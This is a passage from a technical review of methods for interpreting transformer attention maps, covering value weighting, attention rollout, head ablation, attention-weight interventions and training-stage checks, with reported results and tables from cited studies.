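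The change was much larger for [SEP] and punctuation. These tokens received a lot of attention but contributed little, because tokens with higher attention weights tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP]. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though they did not receive consistently less attention. *Scan and Snap* predicts that common words lose attention during training, but in BERT their smaller contribution comes mainly from the values.

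Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both measures against correct word alignments in a German–English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight or the longest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 1.5. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so contributions did not give good alignments in every layer.

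Value weighting measures the length of each token's contribution but not its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may have no effect on later layers. The method is most useful for detecting tokens with high attention weights and tiny value vectors, such as many attention sinks. It also avoids the need to remove a sink and rescale the remaining weights, which can be misleading.

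### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, address the mixing of tokens across layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer, adds the skip connection as an identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers together:

R = ½(I + A_L) · … · ½(I + A₁),

where A₁ to A_L are the averaged maps of layers 1 to L. Each entry of R estimates how much of an input token has reached a given position by the last layer. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow.

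They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the prediction. The table shows the average rank correlation between this effect and attention from the [CLS] token.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
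| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw maps in the upper layers were almost uniform and poor guides to the important words, even though the model was 96% accurate. Rollout recovered much of the missing information. It helped far less in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a sentiment task, where the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises these tests because they had no measure of importance independent of the network itself. It proposes a method that, unlike rollout, gives a separate map for each possible class.

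In deep models, rollout also tends to produce nearly the same row for every token. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained models with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from blood measurements, with one token per measurement. They measured the difference between two rows as half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, which is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that give weight to entirely different tokens. The largest difference between any two rows was 0.17 with 3 layers and 0.0000015 with 20. The models predicted age about equally well at every depth.

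Most of this convergence comes from the method itself. If attention is perfectly even in all L layers, the rollout matrix is

R = 2^(−L) I + (1 − 2^(−L)) U,

where U is the even map, and the largest difference between rows is 2^(−L). This is 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20, close to the values in the trained models. Training did affect the row that all tokens came to share. Its distance from a uniform row, measured as the sum of absolute differences, was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and 0.018 in untrained ones. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information, not as a causal explanation.

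Rollout leaves out the values, the feed-forward layers and differences between heads. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models with a causal mask unless users correct for how many tokens each position can attend to.

### Ablation

Ablation directly tests whether a head influences the model's predictions. Researchers set the head's output to zero, or replace it with an average, and measure how the predictions change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) explains how the result can still mislead. The output matrix mixes all the heads in a layer, so setting values to zero after this step does not isolate one head. Accuracy near 100% can also hide a real loss of confidence. The study therefore recommends using a continuous measure with room to change, and comparing the head with matched heads on data not used to choose it.

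*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) applies such controls to models that process images and text. It compares heads selected as important for vision with random heads from the same layers, and with random heads that also pay a similar amount of attention to the image. In seven of eight sets, removing the selected heads did more damage than removing any of the 20 random draws of either kind. The amount of attention these heads pay to the image therefore could not explain why they mattered.

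Small effects are hard to judge without such a comparison. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), removing six heads reduced F1 by 0.007 to 0.015, depending on how the researchers chose them. In one group, F1 fell most when they chose heads using a score that combined the size and direction of each head's contribution, but in the other group it fell more when they used direction alone.

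An ablation that has no effect is ambiguous too, because other heads may compensate. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Some of its attention maps partly matched known relations between genes. However, masking heads, destroying attention patterns and removing feed-forward layers did not reveal a small group of components responsible for predicting the effects of changes to genes. The paper suggests that the values and feed-forward layers compute these predictions. But since removing feed-forward layers had no clear effect either, the results are better evidence of redundancy than of where the computation happens.

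For image maps, researchers can remove pixels, starting with those that receive the most attention, and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. A steep fall suggests that the map marks areas the model uses. *CAMAL* (2026) reports steeper falls for models that learned to attend to outlined objects than for models trained with earlier attention-guiding methods. But missing pixels also make a picture unlike ordinary photographs, which could itself lower confidence, so repeating the test with randomly chosen pixels is a useful control.

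### Changing only the attention weights

Removing a head removes its values along with its map. To test the map alone, researchers have to change where the head attends and leave the rest in place. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) did this in four language models by raising the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters did not improve significantly. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones almost cancelled out. A larger LLaMA model got worse, but it was tested with only two random seeds.

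These results count against the idea that more attention to such tokens generally helps. They don't show that attention is unimportant, because the same increase in every head could help some heads and disrupt others. Dangal and Shakya also did not check whether attention had risen at the longer distances where they looked for benefits.

Their second argument, that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, is weaker. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90% in the smaller LLaMA and by 82% in OPT, and OPT ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA. The model that kept more attention did better, as the explanation they reject would predict, but two models are too few to settle the question.

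*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model followed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model succeeded and 0.011 when it failed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The study describes attention weights as a routing signal, not a direct measure of information use. However, averaging over all heads could hide a few that determine the outcome.

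### Tests at several checkpoints

Researchers have repeated some of these tests, mostly ablations, during training. For example, Xu removed fading induction heads, Adler and colleagues replaced head outputs with averages, and Dahiya and Blondin studied heads that suppress a repeated name.

Baherwani and colleagues removed single heads from Pythia checkpoints and ranked them by the change in the probability of the correct token. Many of the most influential heads, especially in early checkpoints, behaved like attention sinks, and their maps did not show what they contributed. The researchers excluded heads whose attention to the first token rose at every position from the checkpoint before a new ability appeared to the checkpoint after. They needed this rule because a developing sink may not yet be the token with the highest weight.

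*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests the attention maps of two heads in Pythia-14M that seem to help with ambiguous words. At each training checkpoint, it replaces the heads' query and key matrices either with zeros or with their values from step 1. This removes what the heads have learned about where to attend, but they can still pass on information. The controls are heads from the same layer that respond less to the relevant context.

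Nobody appears to have run the uniform baseline and the adversarial training of 2019 at successive checkpoints of one transformer, and the same seems true of rollout. We therefore know little about how the results of these tests change during training.

### Which check to use at each stage

The easiest check to run is an untrained control, which uses the same architecture, input and colour scale but new random weights. This matters for image maps because, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains, an edge detector can produce a clear picture that has nothing to do with the model's decision. The test randomises a trained model's layers one after another and compares the resulting maps with the original. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), maps from a small DeiT model broke down when its layers were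 randomised. This kind of breakdown shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but not that the prediction depends on the map.

Untrained models can also score highly on measures that seem to require understanding. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies automated interpretability ratings to features extracted from the internal vectors of Pythia models. The ratings were similar for trained and randomised models, and fell close to chance only when noise replaced the input. Structure in the input can make attention maps look meaningful in the same way, though the study doesn't measure them.

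Shuffling the input words shows whether an attention pattern depends on position or content. If the bright columns in the map stay in place, the head is following position or attending to a sink. If they move with the words, the pattern depends on content. This can also happen in an untrained head, so the test works best alongside a comparison with the model at initialisation.

In *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026) use attention maps cautiously. Their transformer identifies the symmetry of crystals from X-ray patterns, where weak or missing peaks are important clues. Early maps covered minor peaks as well as major ones, as the researchers had hoped. When they compared three correct predictions with three errors from a later model, attention differed only modestly. They treat the maps as diagnostics, not as proof that the model reasons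 from missing peaks.

| Stage | What a map can show | Typical misreading | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Effects of the random weights, the mask and similarities in the input | The model already recognises the object or word | New random weights, with the same colour scale |
| Early | The first departures from the starting pattern | Attention to a token means that the model understands its role | Shuffled input, and comparison with step 0 |
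| Middle | Selective patterns and growing sinks | Lower entropy means that the head has found relevant information | Value weighting, and entropy without the sink |
| Late | Where specialised heads attend | A bright token is important, or a fading one no longer matters | Ablation with matched control heads, and the head's direct contribution to the output |
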